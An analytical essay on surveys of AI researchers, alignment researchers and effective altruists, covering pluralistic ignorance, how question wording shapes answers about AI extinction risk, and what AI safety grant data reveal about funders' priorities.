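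Pluralistic ignorance is the worse problem for anyone trying to learn about a community from its members, because asking more members doesn't correct a false picture they all share. If each member's estimate of what others believe only leans towards their own opinion, asking a good mix of members will cancel out most of the error.

### AE Studio's surveys of 2024

The most direct test of what members of this community think other members believe comes from AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and, in a separate survey, about 250 effective altruists who worked on other causes. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Researchers had to have a current grant to be eligible, and effective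 altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a cause.

Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first as "I think X" and later as "I think the community believes X". The table shows the main mismatches between the two sets of ratings. "Capabilities work" means research that makes AI more powerful, whether or not it also makes AI safer.

| Question | Respondents' own views | What they thought the community believed |
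|---|---|---|
| Researchers: will there be AGI within five years? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Researchers: are alignment and capabilities work incompatible? | Fairly strong disagreement | They are incompatible |
| Researchers: should alignment be more multidisciplinary? | Over 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| Effective altruists: how promising is AI risk as a cause? | 3.84 out of 5 | 4.43 out of 5 |
| Effective altruists: should longtermist causes be the movement's main focus? | About 25% agreed | Over 40% agreement |

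Both groups, especially the effective altruists, also overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence and underestimated how much it valued hard work and getting on with people. Researchers were more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, though most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment.

The researchers predicted each other's views very well on one subject, which kinds of safety research they favored. They most favored interpretability and evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and least favored theoretical work. Their predictions had the same order. MATS reported in a comment that its applicants and mentors had similar preferences.

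The mispredictions are gaps between averages, so they are evidence of pluralistic ignorance, though AE Studio called them a "false consensus effect". Testing for false consensus would require checking whether researchers who expected AGI soon were more likely to think their colleagues did too. Anyone can do this with the anonymised data AE Studio released.

The format exaggerates some of the gaps. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers agree with a statement, and all 100 know that 60 agree. When asked whether the community believes the statement, all of them could reasonably tick "somewhat agree". A chart would show 60% agreement next to 100% predicted agreement, although nobody had made a mistake.

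Rounding to the nearest answer option can't explain the result on AGI, because researchers who knew that most of their colleagues doubted it would arrive within five years should have ticked "disagree". The same is true of capabilities work, although two respondents found those questions unclear. Rounding can explain only part of the gap on AI risk. If everyone had known the true average of 3.84, they would have picked "somewhat promising", which scores 4. The average prediction was 4.43, so at least 43% must have picked "very promising", which scores 5.

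Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used a better format in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in the neighbouring field of natural language processing, which builds software that handles human language. They asked respondents what percentage of the field would agree with each statement. They defined the field as anyone who had co-authored at least two papers at its main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 took part.

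The survey's respondents knew that the field was split on AGI. But they predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, and only 17% did. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were only "slightly confident".

Even the 17% is uncertain, because about 5% of the field answered. But Michael and colleagues could compare their respondents with the field's membership records, and found too many Americans and too few people from Asia in their sample. AE Studio had no comparable list of alignment researchers.

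### Who answered AE Studio

About 80% of AE Studio's alignment sample had funding for their work, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents named employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Some readers still doubted that the sample was typical. One had quit the survey halfway because it was long and asked questions he didn't care about. He guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior, with more time to spare.

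Another reader had filled in the survey after seeing it on the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, because he wanted the programme to get the $40. He wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. The programme received 37 of the researchers' 93 donations, more than any other charity. AE Studio replied that only 7 of its 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp. That limits the problem, but people outside the camp may also have wanted to help it.

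The survey's results depend partly on who answered. The same reader found that about 55% of the researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio said its main results held up when it filtered the data in various ways. Filtering can show whether junior and senior respondents differ, but it can't show how the people who closed the form would have answered.

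AE Studio also had an interest in the results, because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches to alignment. It admits that most of these would fall under the theoretical work that respondents liked least. It argued that funders should support more of these approaches because researchers don't think the field is on track. The survey result doesn't establish this, since someone who thinks the field is failing might instead want a pause, which most respondents supported, or far more people working on interpretability. The company disclosed its interest and published its data, so there is more reason to doubt its interpretation than its numbers.

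### Whether effective altruists misjudged their own movement

In AE Studio's sample, effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but they expected the movement to rate AI risk highest. The company concluded that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism". David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, objected that this was overstated.

In his much larger samples, AI risk came out roughly level with global poverty, and animal welfare was clearly behind both. He also thought the word "lukewarm" obscured the split between more and less engaged members, since the average could look lukewarm even if few members were.

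AE Studio replied that nearly everyone in its narrower sample was highly engaged. But that makes the result harder to explain, because Moss had answers from over 500 people working at EA organisations and over 800 doing direct work on a cause, and both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest.

The donation records also cast some doubt on how engaged the sample was. AE Studio lists 164 donations on behalf of about 250 effective altruists, so roughly a third either fell short of five hours a week or didn't choose a charity.

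AE Studio's better argument was that the two surveys asked different questions. Its own asked how "promising" each cause was, and a respondent can call every cause very promising. The EA Survey asks how to divide resources, which forces people to think about trade-offs. Moss agreed that this could explain some of the difference, and added that "promising" might suggest a cause that is still small. He also noted that someone might favour longtermist causes and still dislike how the movement had shifted towards them. AE Studio later changed its heading on the EA Forum to say that effective altruists were "not collectively aligned" about longtermism, and said it would trust Moss's figures over its own when deciding what to do.

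This dispute also affects the misprediction. AE Studio asked people to predict the views of the whole movement, then compared their predictions with the answers of its own 250 respondents. It noted that the predictions looked more like Moss's 2020 results than its own. If the EA Survey is more accurate, AE Studio's respondents understood their movement quite well, and their apparent mistake about AI risk came largely from an unusual sample.

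The finding that respondents overestimated support for longtermism is more credible. They expected clear support, but the EA Survey later that year also found that members were, on average, neutral about a strong statement of longtermism.

There is no comparable survey against which to check the result for alignment researchers, and the result is now dated. Five years from 2024 is 2029, and by late 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected AI to outperform the best human researchers well before then. The opinion that the researchers wrongly attributed to their colleagues may therefore turn out to be right.

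### Why some guesses are better than others

People usually infer what a large group thinks from the members they see and hear most, who may not be typical. Miller's review gives several examples. At Vassar, a liberal American college, students in the early 1970s thought their peers were more liberal than those peers really were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were also the loudest. Prison guards with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, which made guards in general seem harsher than they were.

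Something similar could explain AE Studio's result on AGI. Researchers who expect AGI in fifteen years may be less likely to write about it than those who expect it in three, who have a more urgent reason to, so forum readers would see more short forecasts than long ones. AE Studio didn't test this, but someone could by asking respondents how much they read the forums and checking whether the heaviest readers are the worst at predicting other members' views.

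Researchers may have predicted preferences about research so well because they can see what their colleagues work on. But visible behaviour may have misled effective altruists. AE Studio noticed that their predictions matched where the movement's money went better than they matched respondents' own opinions, and suggested that they were attributing the priorities of big funders such as Open Philanthropy to everyone.

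Correcting such mistakes can change what people do. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tested this in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*. They studied 452 first-year students at Princeton, where earlier research had found that students overestimated their peers' comfort with heavy drinking. The students attended discussion groups in their first weeks on campus. Some groups, chosen at random, learned about this misperception, while the others discussed how to make responsible decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the others. Because the experiment relied on self-reports, these students may have become less willing to admit to drinking.

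AE Studio proposed that communities regularly test how well they know their own members' views, much as forecasters check their predictions. The results would have to be recent. A researcher who learned in 2024 that most colleagues doubted AGI would come within five years may be spreading a new misperception if they still repeat this in 2026.

### Reluctance to give one's true probability

Another possible explanation for the AGI result is that many researchers did expect AGI within five years but didn't want to say so, even on an anonymous form. They may have been more comfortable predicting that other researchers expected it. The gap between own and predicted views would then reflect reluctance to answer candidly, and the predictions would be closer to what researchers believed than their own answers were.

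Some evidence suggests that members of this community sometimes hold back their views. One commenter on Bensinger's survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving his true probabilities in an anonymous survey of AI safety researchers in August 2020, apparently the one by Clarke and colleagues. He was giving 65% to things that he expected many reputable effective altruists to put at 10%, and he worried about making himself or the community look weird. He gave his true numbers anyway, but he had not always done so in conversation. After talking to two people who he thought would be put off by high numbers, he noticed that he had given them unusually low estimates of the chance of very powerful AI within ten years.

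Bensinger suspected that pessimists commonly kept quiet about their views. He wrote that people who call a risk likely sound like crackpots prophesying doom, while those who call it unlikely but worth worrying about sound like sober scientists. Pessimists might also fear starting a panic or being blamed for one.

If so, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than people give under their own names. Bensinger's did, ranking about fourth highest among some 15 estimates that another commenter collected. But the same commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation.

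Reputation could also push estimates up. A researcher whose colleagues all expect disaster may be embarrassed to put the risk at 2%, and one whose grant depends on AI being dangerous has a further reason not to say that it probably isn't. Adding a few points to every survey result therefore can't correct for reticence.

### Getting more honest answers

Several surveys of the community have been anonymous, though anonymity protects respondents less in a small field. Bensinger published the answers to his survey without names, but his chart showed each respondent's type of work and any employer they had named. Only five people said they worked at MIRI, so their colleagues might have been able to guess who gave which answers. Respondents could avoid this by leaving out their employer, and 17 of the 44 did.

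A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the people running the survey. Suppose 400 researchers take part and the organisers split them at random into two groups of 200. One group sees three harmless statements:

- I drink coffee most days.
- I have lived in more than one country.
- I have a pet.

One group sees three statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I expect AGI within five years". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

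Suppose each group has 200 researchers, and their answers total 320 in the group with three statements (an average of 1.60) and 390 in the group with four (1.95). Because the organisers formed the groups at random, agreement with the harmless statements should be about equal in both. The sensitive statement therefore accounts for the extra 70, so an estimated 35% of researchers (70/200) expect AGI within five years. If only 20% say so when asked directly, about 15% of researchers may be hiding their view.

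If all four statements are true of somebody, her answer of "four" reveals that the sensitive one is true of her, so the organisers should include a harmless statement that is true of few people. The method assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others.

The bigger problem is precision, because the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If 90% of researchers drink coffee, 50% have lived abroad and 20% have a pet, and these facts are unrelated to each other and to views on AGI, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 15 percentage points. The true share could be from 20% to 50%, so the experiment wouldn't clearly show that anyone was hiding anything. With AE Studio's 125 researchers, the margin would be about 27 points. A 5-point margin would require nearly 3,800 people, about twice the number who rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey.

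That may be why no one seems to have published a list experiment on the AI safety community. The EA Survey is probably the only regular survey large enough for one, and even there the experiment could detect reticence only if it were widespread.

A list experiment would also address only part of the commenter's unease. Nobody could work out his answer, so it wouldn't make him look weird. But he was worried about the community's image too, and the organisers would still publish the total.

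AE Studio has already asked members to predict what other members believe. If people are reluctant to admit a view but happy to attribute it to others, their predictions may reveal it. But predictions alone can't show whether people are hiding their own views or misjudging everyone else's. To help distinguish the two, the organisers could randomly assign members to answer either anonymously or under their own names. If both groups gave the same answers, reticence towards colleagues would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between members' stated views and their predictions. Pluralistic ignorance, in which members misjudge what others believe, would be a more likely one.

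## How the wording of a question changes the answer

People can seem to contradict themselves when two surveys ask them different questions. In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In March 2026, a larger survey reported that only 3% of AI researchers said existential risk worried them most. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. But one team concluded that concern about extinction was widespread among researchers, and the other that it was rare.

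Few respondents to either survey belonged to the AI safety community, so the results can't show what its members believe. The respondents are useful here as a comparison group, because thousands of people answered and the questions about risk took several forms.

### Four kinds of answer

A question about AI risk may record any of these:

- **A probability:** how likely the respondent thinks an outcome is.
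- **A worry:** how much the outcome troubles them, or how much concern they think it deserves.
- **A priority:** how much effort or money they think it should get.
- **Agreement with an argument:** whether they accept a particular reason for expecting it.

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, asked about all four in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, though most questions went to a random subset of them.

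| Kind of answer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | Median 5% |
| Worry | How much concern does AI-made false information, such as deepfakes, deserve? | 86% "substantial" or "extreme" |
| Priority | Should society prioritise AI safety research more than it does? | 70% yes |
| Argument | Does the claim that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" point at an important problem? | 54% "very important" or higher |

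The argument in the last row comes from Stuart Russell. Most respondents thought the problem it describes was very important and unusually hard, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Someone could also agree with Russell that AI will pursue badly specified goals and still doubt instrumental convergence, the founding claim that it will therefore seek power. Respondents rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance.

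The 70% figure also doesn't show which kind of safety research respondents wanted. The survey defined safety research as anything aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, so a respondent who wanted more work on biased hiring software and none on AI takeover could have said yes. Grace and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in the word "concerning", which a respondent might apply to a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

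### The 5% and the 3%

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at University College London (UCL). The team thinks a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI, and wanted to know whether that debate represents what researchers think.

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
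| Sampling frame | Authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal | Authors of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv |
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Replies analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% started, about 4% analysed |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Form of the question | A probability, as a number | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |

The UCL question was open-ended, and 3,718 respondents answered it. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, which the team revised into a final set of 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people.

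That number depends on how the coders divided the answers into categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. One answer under disempowerment predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable, which sounds very much like the outcome in the AI Impacts question. Together, the three categories account for 8.4% if no one's answer fell into more than one of them. Adding "advanced AI" and "safety", which include fears about superintelligence and about AGI arriving too soon, brings the maximum to 12%.

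Some of those answers surely had nothing to do with extinction, so 12% is an overestimate. The coders also split worries about how people use AI into several categories, and nearly a quarter of all answers fell into at least one. Existential risk would therefore still be a minority worry under any reasonable coding.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

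A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and be almost certain that AI will fill the internet with convincing lies. She would answer 5% when AI Impacts asks for a probability, but "misinformation" when UCL asks what one thing worries her most, because it is already happening. Without changing her views, she would match the median in the first survey and be among the 97% in the second.

If the two samples hold similar views, many researchers must give extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance but name a different main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. The widest count of the UCL answers is 12%. Even if all of those answers came from people who gave at least 5%, that would leave 46% of researchers who gave at least 5% and named a different main worry.

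People can be optimistic about AI overall and still think it could go extremely badly. In the UCL survey, 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). But among AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues write in their abstract that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, but their question was about worry. A researcher who worries most about misinformation might still want governments to spend more on preventing extinction if many people already work on misinformation.

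Asking respondents to name a single worry also produces low percentages for almost every risk. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as *one of* the most severe and urgent risks. The sample was tiny and the interviews were about that subject, but the looser wording must also have raised the number.

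### More recent answers

Both surveys are old for this field. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of a 2024 wave "should be out soon". Three months later, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, she still described them as coming soon.

AI researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, when 35% of AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But AI Impacts had asked which speed would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", so the difference could also come from the wording or the sample.

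*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from one year, each worded differently. The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

### Knowing the arguments and worrying about them

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested both whether experts knew the arguments for AI risk and whether they agreed with them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, and most of the few safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

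The best-known result is that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's tables give 77%). People can agree with this weak statement without being very worried themselves. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements.

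The other well-known result, according to the abstract, is that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the detailed results, the 21% are those who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. At least 14% of respondents must have agreed with this statement even though they had at most heard of the term. The question "Do you accept instrumental convergence?" would miss these people.

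Field found that beliefs tended to cluster into two views:

- **AI as a controllable tool:** future AIs won't have goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent:** advanced AIs will develop drives such as self-preservation, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Experts with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. But these correlations could equally arise if experts were spread along a range between the two views, with most somewhere in the middle, so they don't prove that there are two separate camps.

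Respondents who were familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the others. Knowing about instrumental convergence was more weakly linked to rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

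The presence of safety researchers among the respondents explains part of the gap on scalable oversight, but probably not all of it. Their published averages are all consistent with a group of seven people, none of whom could have agreed about the off switch. About 26 respondents knew the concept of scalable oversight, and about four of them agreed. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed from 15% to 21%, still well below 41%. But only 19 people would be left, so chance could account for much of the remaining difference.

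Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching people the arguments should make them more concerned. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if people who were already concerned read about the subject, or if some people took jobs in AI safety for other reasons and picked up the vocabulary and the worry from their colleagues.

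He also ran an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements, read a passage chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The four passages were Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, another by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects.

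So the experiment doesn't support the idea that learning the arguments raises concern, but it was a weak test. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the average changes for two passages would have to differ by almost half a point to be distinguishable from chance. Each person also read only one extract, for less than five minutes, which is very different from taking a course.

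There is better evidence that concerned people seek out the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The event can't have caused this gap, but some of it may come from changes to the question and from AI progress in the two years between the surveys. Some audience members had also probably become concerned by reading similar arguments earlier.

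In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought a lot about these impacts gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If learning about the subject raises researchers' estimates, it seems to raise the typical estimate only slightly.

A course with more good applicants than places could test this properly if it filled its last places by lottery and surveyed the winners and losers a year later. The result would hold only for people interested enough to apply.

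### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

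Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She also argues in the FAQ that researchers' guesses can be informative even if they are inaccurate. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false.

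The survey's varied phrasings allow a partial test of Dietterich's objection. All respondents estimated the chance of extremely bad outcomes on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Each also got one of three questions that didn't make this assumption.

| Wording | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |
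| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

The assumption that Dietterich disliked doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the question that made it produced the fewest high answers.

The median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. This is odd, because if people lose control of AI and die out, then AI has caused extinction, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. But the answers differ less than the medians suggest. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. Of those asked the broad question, 47% did so, compared with 51% for the narrow one, and with samples of this size chance alone could produce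 a gap of almost five points.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the survey asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% expected machines to surpass people at every task in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. These forecasts are badly out of date, but the gaps show how much a change of format can matter.

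Every version of the question mentioned extinction, so none of this answers Dietterich's deeper objection that merely asking about extinction makes it seem plausible. The format of a question can also make a large difference. Karger and colleagues (2023), in a study that Grace and colleagues discuss, gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

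Grace doubts that this explains the 5%. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, and she knows of only one study that has found the effect. Her argument is reasonable, but AI Impacts could settle the question by giving the lightning example to a random half of its next respondents.

As Dietterich's refusal suggests, people who find the questions silly may not answer them. About 15% of the invited researchers responded. Of those, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Grace has good evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% median. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median. She has less evidence about sceptics who never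 began. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey why they did so, and two of the 12 who replied objected to the likely consequences of such research.

The newer expert surveys face similar complaints. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) objected that respondents had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would have had no accurate option.

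### Putting the questions to the safety community

Members of the safety community know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, so surveyors can ask them about particular steps in those arguments. But members can still interpret the same question differently.

Surveys use "AGI" to mean different things. O'Donovan and colleagues left it undefined, and 51% of their respondents agreed that it was inevitable. Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, while the 2026 summit survey defined it as AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs. An alignment researcher might expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2035, since AI can excel at research long before robots can do manual jobs such as plumbing. If one survey reports 2028 and another 2035, the gap may come from their definitions rather than from disagreement within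 the community.

Surveys use "disempowerment" to mean different things. AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, while UCL's category covered any loss of human agency or meaning through automation. The summit's respondents also disagreed about what the term covers. Grace acknowledges that she doesn't know how much of her respondents' 5% refers to literal extinction, and some of those respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

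A survey of the community could avoid much of this by describing outcomes instead of naming them. It could ask for the probability that AI kills nearly everyone by 2100, and separately for the probability that most people survive but can never again overrule AI systems. It could then ask which outcome worries respondents most, where the next hundred researchers should work, and whether an AI with an arbitrary goal would usually try to avoid being switched off. The organisers could give a random half of the respondents the terms "AGI" and "disempowerment" without definitions, then compare the results to see how much those terms distort the answers.

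## What grants and jobs show about priorities

Grants and careers help check survey answers because they don't depend on question wording. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a guide from the grants platform Manifund for people seeking or giving money. Its figures add up to about $566 million from the field's main funders in 2025. About $409 million of that, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

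Inferring revealed priorities from such figures takes some assumptions. Suppose a funder gives 70% of its AI money to technical research and 10% to governance. Anyone who concludes that the funder considers technical research more important is assuming that

- the funder was free to support either,
- both areas had good applicants, and
- the labels on the grants are accurate.

Even then, the funder may only have been filling gaps that others left. AI companies pay for a lot of technical safety research but have little reason to pay for campaigns to regulate them, so a donor who thought the two equally important would probably give more to the campaigns.

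### Whether funders choose freely

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year until 2024, closed in August 2026. According to Manifund, the fund's managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. If so, the fund's records may understate how much its managers wanted to support policy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants. In 2026 the organisation that runs the process held back some of the recommended grants. It doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Under these rules, an angry campaign for a ban on AI might go unfunded even if the donors thought a ban was the most important goal.

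Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grants writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time is the main limit on the team's work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from the same year, one of its grantmakers writes that an unfilled job usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. When time is this scarce, a $70 million renewal for a group the staff already know is much easier to make than 70 grants of $1 million to strangers. Established kinds of work may therefore get more money than they would if the staff's opinions alone decided the grants.

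### Whether there was anyone to fund

The recruitment post also mentions "critical gaps" for which Coefficient hadn't received good applications. The projects its staff wanted somebody to start included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised auditors and technology for verifying agreements about AI. Coefficient cared enough about such projects to look for founders itself, but a reader of the grants database would find little money going to them and might conclude that they weren't a priority.

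The same problem affects older figures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) explains that in its first years in AI safety the organisation mainly funded talent pipelines and early research centres because the field was so small. Field-building took a large share of the money when there were few researchers to fund.

Good organisations can also stay short of money. A commenter on the recruitment post, who has evaluated grants for SFF, named five groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He couldn't see how Coefficient could have idle money while these groups needed more. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that a group might be trying to diversify its funders, might be waiting in the queue, or might have had a grant too recently for the staff to consider another. Or more money might do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's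 standard for funding. The gap shows the funder's priorities only in this last case, and nobody can tell from a grants database which case applies.

### What the databases contain

Coefficient publishes the recipient, amount and date of most of its grants. For 2025, Manifund counted 189 grants worth $324.3 million in Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and 43 worth $85.0 million in a fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. These totals aren't final. The second fell by $12 million in two weeks in September 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was also still missing from the database months after it was announced.

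Other funders' records have gaps too. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 of the fund's 823 grants. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million in 2026, but by November the foundation had published no list of its AI grants.

The biggest omission from the grant figures is safety staff at AI companies, whose salaries aren't grants. Arb Research, which reviews the technical field every year, estimates that the companies have the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people working on "iterative alignment", adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its output. If each cost $1 million a year, the starting pay MacAskill mentions for safety researchers at some companies, the total would be $500 million, nearly as much as all the grants on Manifund's list for 2025. Many of these people also make chatbots more pleasant to use,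 so it isn't clear how much of that money counts as safety spending.

### Who sorts the grants

Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It doesn't break these totals down by area.

The labels on individual grants don't reliably show what funders prioritize. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a page of the older database, lists a governance institute, an advocacy group and a university cryptography project under a single heading. But a course that trains engineers for alignment jobs was listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. A total of the grants with the AI label would therefore include the advocacy group but miss the alignment course.

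Outsiders have therefore sorted the grants themselves. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned 89 organisations to one or two causes each, based on their websites. A LessWrong analysis, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants from 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), one author's history of the field based on 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, sorts grants by type of work.

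| Money covered | Result | Who sorted it |
|---|---|---|
| SFF, 2025: $34.2 million | 86% AI, 7% biosecurity | One EA Forum author |
| Open Philanthropy's technical grants, 2024: $28 million | 68% evaluations and benchmarks | A LessWrong analysis |
| Grants from many sources, 2005 to mid-2026: $764 million | 43% field-building | The author of *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |

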